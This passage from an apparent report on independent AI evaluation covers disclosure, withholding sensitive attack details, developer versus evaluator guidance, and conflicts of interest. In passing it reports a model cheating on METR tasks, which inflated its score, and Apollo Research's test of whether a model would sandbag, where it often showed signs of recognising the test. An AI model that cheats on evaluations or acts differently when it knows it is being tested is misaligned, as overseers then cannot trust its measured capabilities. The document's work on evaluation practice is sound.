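The other differences come from who can see the questions. With the rerun, readers can check the questions and logs themselves, so the evaluator can be brief about how the researchers built the benchmark but should mention known errors, possible contamination and the developer's own score. With the private test, readers have to rely on the evaluator's account of who wrote the questions, who checked them and who has seen them. An outside check of even 30 questions helps because it is the only evidence about the answer key that doesn't come from the evaluator.

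The intervals use the formula for repeated runs from the section on Epoch AI, with the same amount of variation between replies as in that section's example. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that almost every evaluation include such an interval.

### What evaluators should keep secret

Publishing everything could do harm, since a full report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help others do it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness by default, but says evaluators should consider withholding datasets with dangerous content, details of successful attacks, and test questions that could contaminate future models.

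It also recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. For example, an evaluator that finds an attack that gets past a model's filters on nerve agents could tell the public how often the attack worked, describe the method to a government institute, and send the developer the exact prompts.

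When an evaluator can't publish a dataset, it can still describe how it created and checked the questions, and perhaps publish made-up examples. Withholding only a few questions does little to prevent contamination, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada therefore suggests withholding a large share, though it notes that evaluators still disagree on how much.

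Readers also need some assurance that secrecy isn't hiding weak evidence. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in its report. An outside evaluator could do the same. This is better than letting the evaluator alone decide what to withhold, because someone without a stake in the report would have seen both the full and published versions.

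The Canadian list of reasons for withholding doesn't include trade secrets, but SecureBio's rules and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter both allow redactions to protect intellectual property. Those redactions are the hardest for outsiders to judge. A statement from a third party that had seen the full report would have been especially useful when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment.

Governments haven't settled these questions either. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, completed its first joint guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The guidance is meant to help third-party evaluators and make their results easier to compare, but it covers only automated tests. The Canadian advice also applies to human testers who look for ways around safeguards. UK AISI reports that when the network's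 members discussed evaluation practice, they left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a standard report template should be.

### What developers' guidance leaves out

Developers have written their own guidance, which is more useful on testing than on independence. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators state whether they are testing how much a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. Each of these needs a different set-up. Evaluators should then report the scaffold and the budget, and explain how they checked for problems that could distort the score.

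OpenAI gives good reasons for this. When UK AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR's staff then read the records and found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, which lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

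Along with a model's score, readers need to know how often it showed signs of recognizing the test, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently outside the test. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it learned that a high score might delay its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, it showed signs of knowing that its alignment was being tested.

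However, OpenAI's playbook does not cover who should pay the evaluator, who controls the report's wording or who can block it. It also suggests Codex, OpenAI's own open-source agent software, as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing coding models, which could favour OpenAI's models.

OpenAI offers evaluators more than ordinary access. It has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' written reasoning since GPT-5, and it advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. But OpenAI decides what each evaluator needs. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, similarly describes what members do "where appropriate". It presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and add independent methods and expertise.

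The evaluators' September letter, which now has more than 200 signatures, is much more demanding. Embedded evaluators would have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, speak to staff one-on-one and report directly to the company's board. They would have full editorial control. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy, and it couldn't retaliate over an unflattering conclusion.

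Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising such work around specific safety claims made by the developer. The evaluator tries to verify or disprove each claim and publishes the result. This would make it easier to notice when an awkward subject has been left out, provided that someone other than the developer can also add claims.

OpenAI's guidance differs from the evaluators' partly because each side concentrates on what the other might get wrong. OpenAI worries about evaluators who use a poor scaffold or miss cheating, while evaluators worry about developers who restrict access or delete findings. Readers need to know both how the test was run and how much control the developer had over access and publication, because either a badly designed test or a developer's power to suppress the result can make an evaluation of little use.

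### Problems that disclosure can't fix

If an evaluator discloses that the developer paid it, readers know that the result might favor the developer because the evaluator hopes for another contract, but they can't tell how much to adjust the score. If the disclosure makes them trust the evaluator more, they may even adjust it too little.

Access creates a similar problem, and AEF-1 can't solve it, as Bak-Coleman points out. An evaluator may go easy on a developer to be allowed to test its next model, even though there is no deal to disclose. Charnock and colleagues, in their proposal for embedded evaluators, suggest that both sides agree on access rights before the work begins, so that the developer can't restrict them when the evaluator finds something worrying. That would protect the current evaluation, but to protect the next one, someone other than the developer would have to be able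 to insist on access.

Disclosure can also come too late, as it did for many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath.

A standard for published reports also cannot reveal an evaluation that nobody published. Readers could notice a missing result if evaluators publicly announced each test before running it, including the model and the planned publication date. Social scientists already register many studies this way. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a registration, but in June 2026 it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.
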